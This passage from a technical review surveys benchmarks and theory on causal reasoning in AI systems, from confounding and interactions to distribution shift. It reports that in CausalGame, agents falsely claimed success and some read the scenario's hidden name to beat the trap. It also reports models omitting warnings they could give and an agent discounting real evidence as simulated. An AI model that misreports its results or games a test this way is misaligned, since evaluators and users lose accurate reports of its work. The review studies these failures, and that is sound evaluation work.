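Some of the drop across the table may have little to do with causal reasoning. The answer to the first question is often written in the passage, while the other two require inference beyond it. People lost less than five points, though, so the passages contained enough information to answer the questions. The tested models are also about a year behind the current leaders. Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, point out that METER's material comes largely from Wikipedia and news, and that few studies test models with misleading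 information. A good score on METER is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would handle intelligence reports, which may be out of date or meant to deceive.

Li and colleagues also gave a model the relevant sentences separately, along with the full passage. This raised its scores by 2.5 to 4.6 points, but someone first had to know which sentences were relevant.

### How the framing of a task affects the answer

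In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) tested whether models warn users that a correlation doesn't support a causal claim. In one of the six business scenarios, firms that had adopted AI had labour costs 15% lower on average than other firms, but the two groups may also have differed in size and industry. Okumura gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 two prompts for each scenario. One asked for an academic examination "from the perspective of causal relationships", and the other asked for advice that could be used at a management meeting.

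Depending on the model, 91.7% to 100% of answers to the academic prompt named a specific problem, such as a confounder. When the user asked for advice instead, only 6.7% to 18.3% did. Nearly all of these remaining warnings came from one scenario, in which the user asked how to judge the matter. In the other five scenarios, the user wanted a recommendation or help presenting one, and only 1 of 200 answers contained an adequate warning.

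After one follow-up sentence asked the models to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships", the warnings reappeared in 73.3% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers and in 93.3% to 100% of the other models' answers. The models could recognise the problem but usually didn't mention it unless asked. Okumura attributes this to training that rewards helpfulness, which is plausible but untested here. The academic prompt had explicitly asked for a causal analysis, so the experiment may mostly show that models give one on request. The prompts were in Japanese, and Claude Opus 4.7 graded all the answers, including its own.

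In all six scenarios the correct response was to withhold a causal judgment, so a fair test would also need cases where caution is wrong, such as scenarios based on randomised trials. The same applies to the abstention questions in CausalDS. Adding the follow-up sentence to every request for advice takes almost no effort, but an organisation should first check that it doesn't also make the system more sceptical of good evidence.

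Anthropic found that framing had a similar effect on an agent at work. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes tests in which the instructions told Claude models that they were in a simulation, although a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic later took the outputs that Claude Mythos 5 had received and showed them to separate copies of the model, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning had clearly treated new evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because only the copies were asked directly whether the outputs were real. But in 72% of its actions, the working model had described the outputs as part of the simulation, so it discounted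 evidence in context that it could otherwise read correctly.

### Changing one detail at a time

An evaluator can look for all of these faults with paired changes, a method that Lee and colleagues trace to language tests from 2020. The system's answer should change when one relevant detail changes, but not when an irrelevant one does.

1. Have people who know the field write the cases and agree in advance which details matter. A model shouldn't do this alone. When Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the causal graphs for CausalDriveBench, human reviewers had to correct 46% of them, most often because it had counted a distractor as a cause.
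2. Run each original case several times, and keep only those the system gets right every time. This removes most lucky guesses.
3. Change one relevant detail and check that the system gives the new correct answer. Remove details as well as adding them, since the models in CounterCount were worse at noticing what was missing.
4. Change one irrelevant detail, preferably a tempting one, and check that the answer stays the same. Caliper's placeholders for familiar words were a change of this kind.
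5. If the system misses a relevant detail, show it that detail alone. A correct reading would mean that the context was the problem.
6. Phrase the request as users will, and test what the system does as well as what it says. Across the 13 models in CausalDriveBench, accuracy on causal questions was almost unrelated to how well they planned the car's path.

Suppose a system advises an army on convoy escorts. According to the file, officers drew lots to give 200 of 400 convoys an escort. Attackers hit 20 of the escorted convoys and 40 of the others, and a captain signed the summary. The user asks how to present the benefit of escorts to the commander. A good answer is that escorts lowered the hit rate by about 10 percentage points, with a plausible range of roughly 3 to 17.

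The paired case changes one sentence to say that officers gave the escorts to the 200 convoys with the most experienced drivers. The numbers are the same, but the correct answer is now that the records can't show how much the escorts helped, because the drivers' experience is a confounder and no convoy with less experienced drivers had an escort. A system that still reports a benefit of 10 points has not accounted for how officers assigned the escorts.

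For the irrelevant change, the evaluator returns to the original file and changes the signature on the summary from a captain's to a general's. The estimate and its range should stay the same. A harder version of the relevant change keeps the drawing of lots but mentions, several pages later, that officers then moved some escorts to convoys with better drivers. The usual assumption that drawing lots makes the comparison fair then no longer holds.

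Lotfinia and colleagues calculate a single score by adding the percentage of answers that changed when they should have to the percentage that stayed the same when they should have, then subtracting 100. A system that responded correctly to 60% of relevant changes and ignored 90% of irrelevant ones would score 50. A system that always gave the same answer would score 0, as would one that chose at random between two answers. With 50 relevant changes, the 60% has a margin of error of about 14 points. A small set of pairs can therefore expose a serious fault but can't reliably rank two similar systems.

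## Testing a system where many causes interact

Changing one detail at a time can't reveal what two changes do together. Suppose a scout drone can spot an ambush and an escort can fight one off, but neither is much use alone. In this invented example, attackers hit 20% of convoys that have neither, 16% of those with only an escort, 16% of those with only a drone, and 4% of those with both. Someone who tested the two measures separately would add up two benefits of 4 percentage points and expect a hit rate of 12%. The interaction is the difference between that and the actual 4%:

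4% − 16% − 16% + 20% = −8 points

Whether two causes interact can depend on the scale used to measure their effects. In the 400 convoy records, escorts lower the risk by 20 percentage points on dangerous routes and by 2.5 on quiet ones, so escort and threat level interact when an analyst measures the effect as a difference in risk. They don't interact when the analyst measures it as a ratio, because escorts halve the risk on both kinds of route.

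### Too many combinations to try

In a factory with 25 controls, there are 25 ways to pick one control to change, 300 ways to pick two and 2,300 ways to pick three. If each control can be turned up or down, the totals rise to 50, 1,200 and 18,400, without counting the choice of how far to turn each one.

Measuring an interaction also takes more data than measuring a single effect. Suppose an army randomly assigns 400 convoys in equal numbers to the four groups in the drone example. The margin of error would be about 7 points for the average benefit of an escort and about 13 for the interaction, so the army could easily miss an interaction of 8 points. It would need about 1,100 convoys to bring the interaction's margin of error down to 8.

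Some kinds of structure make it unnecessary to test every combination. If the effects simply add up, one experiment without changes and 25 with a single change each are enough to predict all 33.5 million on-off combinations. If the effects are sparse, meaning that only a few controls matter, an experimenter can change many at once. If only one control works, they can find it in at most five experiments by changing 13 of the 25, checking whether that helps, and continuing to halve the remaining candidates. Known physics also helps, because its equations describe how causes combine even at strengths that nobody has observed.

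These shortcuts fail when the system lacks the structure they rely on. If two controls work only as a pair, the first halving separates them 52% of the time, and then neither half shows a benefit. A harmful control in the group can also hide the benefit of a useful one. In the worst case, only one of the 300 pairs works, and testing the others gives no hint about which. Trying 15 pairs would then find it 5% of the time.

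### Repairing a system with 15 experiments

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models search such a space. A hidden causal model simulates a production system, such as a greenhouse, a data centre or a hospital ward, whose output has dropped. The language model receives a report listing about 25 controls and 26 measurable signals. A control may act on the cause of the drop, relieve only the symptoms, do harm or do nothing. The researchers assigned these roles at random, so the language model can't use what it knows about greenhouses to work out which control to change.

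In one greenhouse, irrigation runs at about 12 pulses a day instead of the best setting of 25.6, which causes a hidden nutrient problem that damages the leaves. Canopy temperature and soil moisture correlate with the yield only because of a hidden difference between groups of plants. Correcting the irrigation raises the weekly yield from about 690 to about 1,040 grams per square metre.

The agent can measure 400 units as they currently run, or set any combination of controls on a fresh batch of 400. It can also run code on the data it has collected. At each step it sees only the latest result and its own notes. After at most 15 experiments, it recommends a fix and explains the cause. The researchers then run that fix in the hidden model and compare the average true output, U, with that of the best fix they could find:

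benefit = (U(recommended fix) − U(no fix)) / (U(best fix) − U(no fix))

A fix passes if its benefit is at least 0.9, which in the greenhouse means a yield of roughly 1,005 grams. The researchers grade the explanation separately. The agent must name a signal that tracks the hidden cause, identify the misleading correlates, and say in which direction each useful control works. The researchers accept a repair only if both parts pass.

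Twelve models each tried to repair 54 systems. The researchers accepted 43% of GPT-6 Astra's repairs, 32% of GPT-6.1 Sol's and 17% of Claude Opus 5.5's, averaged over three runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models stayed below 4%. Single runs were unreliable. GPT-6.1 Sol's acceptance rates in its three runs on the same 54 systems were 43%, 22% and 31%.

The systems had nine different causal structures, and success depended heavily on which one an agent faced. The table counts working fixes, whether or not the explanation was right.

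| What makes the system difficult | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one control reaches the hidden cause | 83% | 61% | 65% |
| One control improves the reported output but not the true output | 78% | 72% | 72% |
| Too large a dose does harm | 72% | 61% | 37% |
| A confounder makes a harmless signal look like a cause | 61% | 61% | 53% |
| The records include only selected cases | 56% | 50% | 58% |
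| A confounder reverses the apparent direction of an effect | 56% | 39% | 38% |
| Two controls work mainly together | 61% | 50% | 3% |
| Two independent causes each explain part of the loss | 6% | 0% | 2% |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another, and there is a second cause | 6% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Opus 5.5's figures come from 60 systems of each kind. GPT-6's come from only six of each kind, with three runs per system, so 6% means one success in 18 attempts.

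Agents rarely recommended fixes for both causes when a problem had two independent ones. By the counting argument, these problems should be among the easier ones, because an agent can find one cause and then look for the other. Fixing the first cause restores part of the output, which may make the job look finished. The pass mark also makes these results look worse than they are. If each cause accounts for half of the loss, fixing one gives a benefit of 0.5, which fails the test but would still be worth a lot to the plant's owner.

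The GPT-6 models found pairs of controls that work together much more often than blind search would. These controls act mainly in combination but have some effect alone, so testing one by itself may have given a useful hint. Claude Opus 5.5 solved only 2 of its 60 systems of this kind. In the systems with subgroups, it three times worked out exactly which patients or units to treat, but each time it left out the fix for the other cause.

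### Where the investigations stopped

The simulator can grade any experiment as if it were the final answer, so the researchers could see how far each agent got toward a working fix. In its first run, GPT-6 Astra tested a control that acts on the cause, without changing any others, in 94% of systems. It tested such controls in the helpful direction in 89%, but tried a working fix in only 50%. When the GPT-6 models failed, they had usually missed a second control or the right dose. Claude Opus 5.5 more often failed at an earlier stage, and its corresponding figures were 59%, 44% and 39%.

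Agents that tried a working fix recommended it 95% of the time, but only 55% of the working fixes came with a correct explanation of the cause. The explanation matters to a decision-maker who wants to use a fix in another plant, because the fix will work there only if the cause is the same.

Some models improved without retraining. When the researchers allowed 30 experiments instead of 15, the acceptance rate for Claude Opus 5.5's repairs rose from 17% to 30%. When they showed GPT-6 Astra the full history instead of only its notes, its acceptance rate rose from 41% to 56%. The full history made no difference to GPT-6.1 Sol, though, and a 15-point gain is smaller than the gap between two of that model's ordinary runs.

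A simple script found nearly as many working fixes as the best agent. It takes one batch of measurements, ranks the controls by their correlation with the output, and tests the top three in both directions. It then searches for the best dose of the most promising one or two. The script fixed 51% of the 54 systems, while GPT-6 Astra fixed 53% and random changes fixed 13%. On the full set of 540 systems, the script fixed 52.8%, while Claude Opus 5.5 fixed 36.5%.

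The script uses correlation only to choose which experiments to run and then goes by their results, so a misleading correlation usually wastes an experiment rather than leading to a bad fix. It also keeps all its data in memory, which the agents couldn't do. But it fixed none of the systems with two independent causes or with subgroups, and it can't explain the cause well. Such a script costs almost nothing to run, so it is a useful baseline for agents doing this work.

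### When someone else poses the question

In the second part of ACED, the agent is given a question to investigate, such as whether one variable affects another or which treatment helps most patients without harming a protected group. It can still request data and run experiments, but it has only four turns.

Nine of the 17 models that took this part answered at least 96% of the simple questions correctly in at least one agent setup. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 5.5 reached 94% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 90%, although Gemini had recommended a working fix in only 2% of the failing systems. When a question names the action and the outcome, the agent doesn't have to search through 25 controls and 300 pairs of controls. It only has to collect the right data and interpret them correctly. CausalDS, whose stories state the causal graph, also mostly tests whether an agent can collect and interpret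 data.

The two parts of ACED differ in other ways, so the search doesn't explain the whole gap. The second part has no hidden variables, and models that guessed without any data got 38% to 58% of the harder questions right. The models also ranked differently on the two parts. GPT-6 Astra, the best at repairs, got between 41% and 77% of the harder questions right, depending on how the researchers ran the agent. A high score on one part is therefore poor evidence of how well a model will do on the other.

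The random roles remove knowledge that an experienced engineer would use, so ACED scores may understate how well a model would do in a real plant. The scores may also overstate it, because the simulated systems have no faulty sensors or effects that take weeks to appear. ACED's results don't include Claude Fable 5.1, which did well on CausalDS.

### Designing drones from the survivors

In ACED, an agent's experiments return a complete batch of results. *CausalGame*, from a different group (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), makes the experiments misleading. The agent designs a military drone by dividing protection among seven parts, including the engine, wings and antenna. It can send out 200 drones in up to ten batches, but it sees damage only on those that return. It then submits one design, which is scored by the share of 1,000 such drones that survive.

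In one family of scenarios, a working antenna emits signals that help the enemy find the drone, while bad weather can destroy the antenna. Suppose weather destroys the antennas of 50 drones in 100 (invented figures). Of these, 40 return, compared with 25 of the 50 whose antennas still work. The designer sees only the drones that return, and 62% of them have destroyed antennas, compared with half of all the drones. Strengthening the antenna would get more drones shot down because more antennas would keep working, even though the damage the designer sees makes it look like the obvious improvement.

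None of the 30 models produced designs close to the best possible, which have survival rates of 78% to 85% depending on the scenario. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 68.0%, but it is about a year old and several versions behind the Claude Opus 5.5 tested in ACED, so its score doesn't show what current systems can do. Giving GPT-5.5 more time to reason didn't help. Its three settings scored 66.8%, 67.8% and 65.4%. Submitting the initial design unchanged scored 49.0%, and choosing protection at random scored 52.0%.

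Selection bias lowered the average survival rate of agents that ran experiments by about 9 percentage points, from 72.5% when the researchers gave them a balanced sample to 63.8% when they saw only survivors. The loss was about 7 points for agents that received all the data at once and ran no experiments. The researchers suggest that early biased results lead to poorly chosen experiments, which produce more biased results.

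Small batches are another source of error. If an agent splits its drones evenly, each batch has 20. A design with a true survival rate of 70% would then show 80% or more about a quarter of the time. If the agent tested ten such designs, there would be a 93% chance that at least one showed 80% or more. Understanding the mechanism seems to protect against this error. Among sessions where the exploratory batches had shown 75% to 85% survival, agents that had explained the mechanism did 3.0 points better in the final test than in exploration, while the others did 4.5 points worse.

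Few agents managed such an explanation. Language models graded the reports and gave credit for causal reasoning in only 5% to 7% of sessions. The graders agreed only moderately on this part, but the designs also suggest weak understanding. In 9.7% of the antenna sessions, the agent found the right low level of protection for the antenna and then submitted a design with at least twice as much.

The agents' own claims of success were also unreliable. In 39 sessions, the agent claimed success with a design that fell clearly short of the target. Some agents also discovered the scenario's hidden name, which revealed the trap. This discovery raised survival by an average of 18.5 points until the researchers removed the name. An evaluator should measure the result independently and keep the simulator's files out of the agent's reach.

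### Predicting what two genes do together

Biologists face the same counting problem when they change the activity of genes in living cells. One experiment raised the activity of 100 genes one at a time, and of 124 pairs of those genes together. The 100 genes form 4,950 possible pairs, so the experiment tested 2.5% of them. A system that could predict the effects of the remaining pairs would save a great deal of laboratory work. Developers have trained deep neural networks on data from millions of cells partly to make such predictions.

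Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven such networks. They trained them on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then compared their predictions for the other pairs with simple addition:

predicted result for A and B = result for A + result for B − result with no change

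These results are on a logarithmic scale, so adding them multiplies the underlying changes. All seven networks had substantially larger errors than this formula, which uses no data on pairs.

Addition works well here because most of the effects add up. The researchers measured how 1,000 genes responded to each of the 124 pairs and found a clear interaction in only 5,035 of the 124,000 cases, or 4%. The formula assumes that effects add up, so it misses all of these. None of the networks found interactions better than a baseline that predicted no change from untreated cells. They rarely predicted that two genes would strengthen each other's effects, and they were usually wrong when they did.

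The researchers also tested predictions of the effects of altering single genes that were missing from the training data. No network consistently did better than a linear model, or than predicting the average result of the training experiments. The most accurate method was a linear model trained on experiments on another type of cell. Training on large collections of unaltered cells helped only a little, as the causal hierarchy would suggest.

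Later work hasn't settled whether deep networks can do better. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) reports a network that beats several simple methods, and points out that addition may not work where genes interact strongly. An earlier comparison, *PerturBench* (2024), found that some deep networks beat a linear model on the same gene pairs, though the linear model still did well. But *The Delta Gap* (2026) reports that a trivial linear method outperformed every deep network tested on another dataset, and *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) describes a linear method that beat three well-known networks on cell types missing from the training data.

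Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure success. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* notes that the networks do better on some newer measures, and recommends choosing a measure that suits the intended use. For example, average error over all pairs is a poor measure for finding pairs of drugs that work better together than separately, because a method can score well on it without finding any such pairs.

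### Storms stronger than any in the training data

A system that has learned how causes interact at ordinary strengths may still fail at extreme ones. In a tropical cyclone, pressure, wind and the heat released by condensing water affect one another. An AI weather model could in principle learn these relations from weak storms and use them to predict strong ones.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this with a model called FourCastNet. They trained one version on weather from 1979 to 2015, leaving out every sample that contained a Category 3 to 5 cyclone. For a control version, they removed the same amount of data but kept those storms. Both versions then forecast 20 storms from 2018 to 2023, all Category 5, the strongest category.

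The lower the air pressure at a cyclone's centre, the stronger the storm. In the test's weather data, the central pressure of Category 5 storms fell below 970 hectopascals (hPa). The control tracked the storms' intensification fairly well but somewhat underestimated their strength. In the version trained without strong storms, forecast pressures barely went below 980 hPa. When a forecast began with an already strong storm, this version predicted that the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, it forecast a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in its output indicated a problem.

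The two versions were about equally accurate on ordinary weather and weak cyclones, so the usual scores would not have revealed the fault. The control also shows that the missing storms, rather than a shortage of data, caused the fault.

Training on strong storms in one ocean did carry over to another. A version trained without any from the western Pacific matched the fully trained model on 3 of the 13 storms there, and did much better than the version trained without strong tropical cyclones from any ocean. Training on storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure didn't help, probably because a different mechanism drives them. An evaluator judging whether a case is new to a system should therefore check whether the training data include the same mechanism at the same strength, not just a similar value for one variable.

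Known physics helps most in these cases. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models with a leading physics-based one in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. Most of the AI models were more accurate in ordinary conditions, but the physics-based model was better at nearly all forecast lengths for record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2020. The equations of the atmosphere don't cap forecasts near past records, but the AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the old record.

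Newer AI models forecast cyclones much better. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that Google DeepMind's FGN predicted locations better than a leading set of physics-based forecasts for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. It also reproduced the link between low pressure and strong wind, but still underestimated the strongest winds. Training a related system on detailed records of nearly 5,000 cyclones as well as global weather data largely solved this problem. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, report that this system's forecasts of path and strength are as accurate as those that leading operational models make a day or more later. Its five-day forecasts misplaced storms by an average of 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for the leading physics-based system.

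These results show that AI can forecast violent storms when its training data include enough of them. They don't contradict Sun and colleagues' findings, because neither study removed the strong storms from training. Nobody can yet assume that the newer models would predict a storm stronger than any on record.

### Holding back combinations

Sun and colleagues' method works outside meteorology too. An evaluator can ask the developer to leave one kind of case out of training and then test the system on those cases. For the convoy adviser, the omitted cases could be convoys with both an escort and a scout drone. Adding the separate effects of the two measures predicts a hit rate of 12% for these convoys, but the true rate in the example is 4%. With 200 such convoys, the measured rate would usually fall within 3 points of the true one, which is precise enough to show whether the system had learned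 more than addition. If the system also predicts 12%, a planner should not use it to choose combinations of measures, however accurate it is about each measure alone.

The test should also include problems with two independent causes, since every model in ACED failed on these. For example, convoys might arrive late because of worn-out trucks and a badly placed checkpoint. The evaluator should record both how much of the delay the system's advice removes and whether that is nearly all of it. A system that reliably finds one of the two causes is still useful if its users know they have to look for remaining causes.

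## Making a system hold up when conditions change

Developers can prepare a system for changed conditions by building causal structure into it, which requires someone to know the causes, or by training it on data from more varied conditions, which works only if those conditions varied in the right ways. A mathematical result from 2024 shows that, to cope with every kind of change, a system must end up with the same causal knowledge whichever method is used.

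### Why wide competence requires a causal model

Richens and Everitt's theorem is about agents, which are systems that choose actions to reach a goal. Suppose an agent does nearly as well as possible under a very large set of shifts, including changes to every variable that matters to the goal and all random mixtures of those changes. For almost all decision problems, an observer can then reconstruct an approximate causal model of the agent's surroundings from its choices alone. If the agent always chooses perfectly, the reconstruction is exact.

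The proof works by finding the point at which the agent switches from one choice to another. In an invented example, a truck can take a valley road, worth 10 points if dry and 0 if muddy, or a hill road, worth 6 points in any weather. The observer knows these values but not how rain affects mud. The agent always makes the best choice. It knows which shift has occurred but can't see the valley road.

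1. Under the first shift, it always rains. The agent takes the hill road.
2. Under the second shift, the valley road is always dry because engineers have covered it with gravel. The agent takes the valley road.
3. The observer now mixes the two, so that the first shift occurs with probability q and the second otherwise. As q rises from 0, the agent switches from the valley to the hill at q = 0.5.
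4. At the switch, both roads must be equally good. If m is the chance of mud when it rains, the valley road is worth 10 × (1 − 0.5m). Setting this equal to 6 gives m = 0.8.

The observer then repeats the procedure for dry weather, mixing it with a shift that makes the valley road muddy for certain. If the agent switches when dry weather has a probability of two thirds, the chance of mud without rain is 10%. Rain therefore raises the chance of mud from 10% to 80%, so the causal graph has an arrow from rain to mud. The agent's responses to interventions reveal the direction of this arrow, which the PC algorithm couldn't find from records.

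An observer learns less from an imperfect agent. If the agent's choices can be up to half a point worse than the best, it might switch anywhere between q = 0.44 and q = 0.56, and the observer could only place m between 71% and 91%. Richens and Everitt prove that when regret is small, the error in the reconstructed model grows in proportion to the regret, and that weak causal links may be missing from the model. They also prove the converse, that anyone with a nearly correct causal model can find actions with low regret.

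None of this shows that any existing system has such a model. The theorem assumes that an agent is competent across a very wide range of shifts. Nobody could test that fully, and a system that has passed tests on ten shifts has demonstrated only a small part of it. The theorem also covers only problems in which the best action depends on conditions. If the hill road were always best, an agent could choose it without knowing anything about mud. Finally, an agent "has a model" in the theorem's sense if its choices contain enough information to reconstruct one, whether or not it consults one when choosing.

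The original proof also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change its surroundings. This holds for choosing a road, which doesn't affect the rain or mud, but may not hold for sending an escort, which could change what attackers do. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose decisions do change their surroundings.

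The theorem limits what broad training can achieve, though it doesn't show that building in causes is better than learning them. Richens and Everitt consider a system that learns from records of labels and features, such as diseases and symptoms. To adapt to shifts in either one, the system must know which causes which, and it generally can't learn that from the records alone. Unlabelled cases from the changed conditions could in principle help. If neither the training data nor any further assumption settles a causal direction, no learning algorithm can guarantee low regret across all these shifts.

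### Agents that pursue many goals

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) traces this line of work to the good-regulator theorem of 1970, according to which every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. Richens and Everitt point out that the theorem is weaker than its reputation suggests, because a trivial model can satisfy it.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related theorem about agents that can carry out many different instructions. A goal in their setting is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another. The agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance for every such goal. An observer can then work out from its choices how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. If the true probability is P, the error is at most:

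√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error in the estimated probabilities is at most about 11 percentage points with goals of 51 steps and about 5 points with 201 steps. An agent that only pursues immediate results doesn't need to know these probabilities. In a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions, the researchers recovered the probabilities with a low average error even though their agents failed completely at some goals.

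This result covers new goals but not new conditions. It assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its world and that the world's rules never change. The agent can also plan perfectly well without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. Adapting to changed conditions therefore takes strictly more causal knowledge than carrying out new tasks. A buyer shouldn't treat success at many tasks as evidence that a system will keep working when its surroundings change.

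### Searching for relations that stay the same

Developers can build in causal structure without drawing the whole graph by looking for relations that stay constant across several training environments, such as hospitals or districts. Invariant causal prediction, a method from 2016, keeps the features whose relation to the outcome is the same in every environment. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) describes the method's assumption that some parts of the data vary between environments but the underlying causal mechanisms stay the same.

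Suppose a system has to predict which roads hide a bomb, and half of them do (all figures here are invented). One cue is whether the shops in the nearest village are closed, because villagers who know about a bomb stay indoors. Predicting a bomb when the shops are closed and no bomb when they are open is right 95% of the time in one district and 85% in another, an average of 90%. The other cue is whether the road has a culvert, a drainage pipe in which attackers can hide a bomb. Culverts help cause bombings, and predicting from them alone is right 75% of the time in both districts. The two cues err independently.

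Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), introduced in 2019, extends the idea to complex inputs such as images. It trains two parts together: φ, which turns the raw input into features, and f, which turns the features into a prediction. With Rₑ as the average error in environment e, the objective is:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(f∘φ), subject to f being the best possible choice for φ in every environment at once

In the example, closed shops should mean a 95% probability of a bomb in one district and 85% in the other, so no single f is best in both. The culvert means a 75% probability in both. IRM should therefore drop the shops and keep the culvert.

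Training a neural network under this constraint is hard, so the usual version, IRMv1, replaces it with a penalty:

minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(φ) + λ (slope of Rₑ(w·φ) at w = 1)² ]

The number w multiplies every prediction. If changing w would reduce the error in some environment, the error's slope with respect to w isn't zero there, and the penalty, weighted by λ, increases.

This substitute is unreliable. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, showed that it can miss the intended invariance on very simple problems modelled on the ones that motivated IRM. It can then do worse in new environments than plain training, which minimises the average error on the pooled data. It is also extremely sensitive to which cases are in the sample. Xiao and Madhyastha (2021), in *A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation*, found that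 its results depend heavily on the settings training starts from. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that even the ideal solution to the objective often fails to recover the best invariant predictor.

Broader comparisons were also disappointing. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) found that no method designed for new environments systematically beat plain training on image datasets. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) reports a similar result for most methods on WILDS, a benchmark of difficult real-world shifts, but its own causally motivated method beat plain training on almost all the datasets.

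A possible reason is that different causal structures require different invariances. If a disease causes symptoms, the symptoms of people with the disease should look the same in every hospital. If the features cause the outcome, the probability of the outcome given those features should stay the same. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, show that enforcing the wrong invariance discards useful information. Their method tries three kinds and gives preference to whichever the data can satisfy without losing accuracy. They report the best accuracy so far on three standard image benchmarks. The method reduces the need for causal knowledge, but it requires more varied data, with training environments that differ enough to distinguish the three kinds of invariance.

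### Causal features against all features

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the simpler idea of giving an ordinary learning algorithm only the features that cause the outcome. They used 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset had natural groups, or domains, such as people of different races in the diabetes data, so the researchers could train models on some groups and test them on others.

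They used published research to label features. A feature is "causal" if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. The "arguably causal" features include all of these, plus others that plausibly affect the outcome. For diabetes, education is causal, obesity is only arguably causal because diabetes treatment can also lead to weight gain, and high blood pressure is a consequence.

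| Number of features | All | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Receiving food stamps | 28 | 25 | 12 |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were the most accurate in both familiar and new domains, within the margin of error. In seven tasks, they also lost significantly less accuracy when moved from familiar to new domains than models that used only causal features. The causal models lost less only when predicting hospital deaths, because they predicted the more common outcome for nearly everyone. Five tasks had features that were clearly consequences of the outcome, and adding these to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains in all five.

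Causal methods didn't help either. On the eight tasks with enough training domains, IRM and four others never beat an ordinary model that used the arguably causal features. The PC algorithm found a cause in only 4 of the 14 tasks where the researchers tried it, and invariant causal prediction did so in 1 of 6.

The researchers trained another 468,000 models to check these findings. They tested 500 random subsets of features for each task, and subsets clearly beat the full set on only one task, predicting whether students answer a question correctly. All of those better subsets left out the skill that the question tested, which is certainly a cause of the answer.

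A model that uses 5 of 7,491 features lacks most of the available information, so the comparison puts the causal approach at a disadvantage. The comparison also concerns forecasts, and someone who needs to know what an action would achieve still has to deal with confounding, however well a model with all the features predicts. But the result undermines the common sales argument that a predictor will work well in new settings because its developers restricted it to causes. Nastl and Hardt say that supporters of causal techniques should provide real datasets on which those techniques succeed. They suggest one candidate, predicting deaths in a hospital that changes its record-keeping system.

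The findings are consistent with the theory. Causal features guarantee the lowest worst-case error if the records include every direct cause, the mechanism behind the outcome stays fixed, and the other variables can change by any amount. Ordinary datasets usually lack some of the causes, and the changes between their domains may be mild. The mechanism can also vary. For example, Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes improved teaching in Tennessee but helped much less in California.

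### Hidden causes as an explanation

According to Reddy and colleagues, these results come from hidden confounding. If a common cause is missing from the records and its frequency changes, the relation between the recorded causes and the outcome also changes, so restricting a model to those causes doesn't make it stable. Other features can help by indicating the missing cause, even if they have no effect on the outcome.

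In the convoy example, a predictor that uses only the escort, a causal feature, predicts that attackers will hit 12% of unescorted convoys, but the true rate becomes 20% when three quarters of the routes are dangerous. The records might also show whether crews wore body armour, which they do on 90% of dangerous routes and 10% of quiet ones. Armour doesn't prevent attacks, but it indicates how dangerous the route is. A predictor trained on both features would predict a rate of 16.3% for unescorted convoys after the shift, an error of 3.7 points instead of 8.

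Reddy and colleagues compared methods on tables of records that overlap with Nastl and Hardt's. Boosted trees and the neural network were trained in the ordinary way. Boosted trees add up many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Group DRO minimises the error in the training group where it is highest, and V-REx penalises differences in error between environments.

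| Average accuracy in new domains | Causal features | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| V-REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

For boosted trees, nearly all of the gain came from adding arguably causal features, and the remaining features added only 0.3 points. Three of the other four methods did slightly worse with all the features than with the arguably causal ones. Much of the harm in using only causal features therefore seems to come from defining "causal" too strictly.

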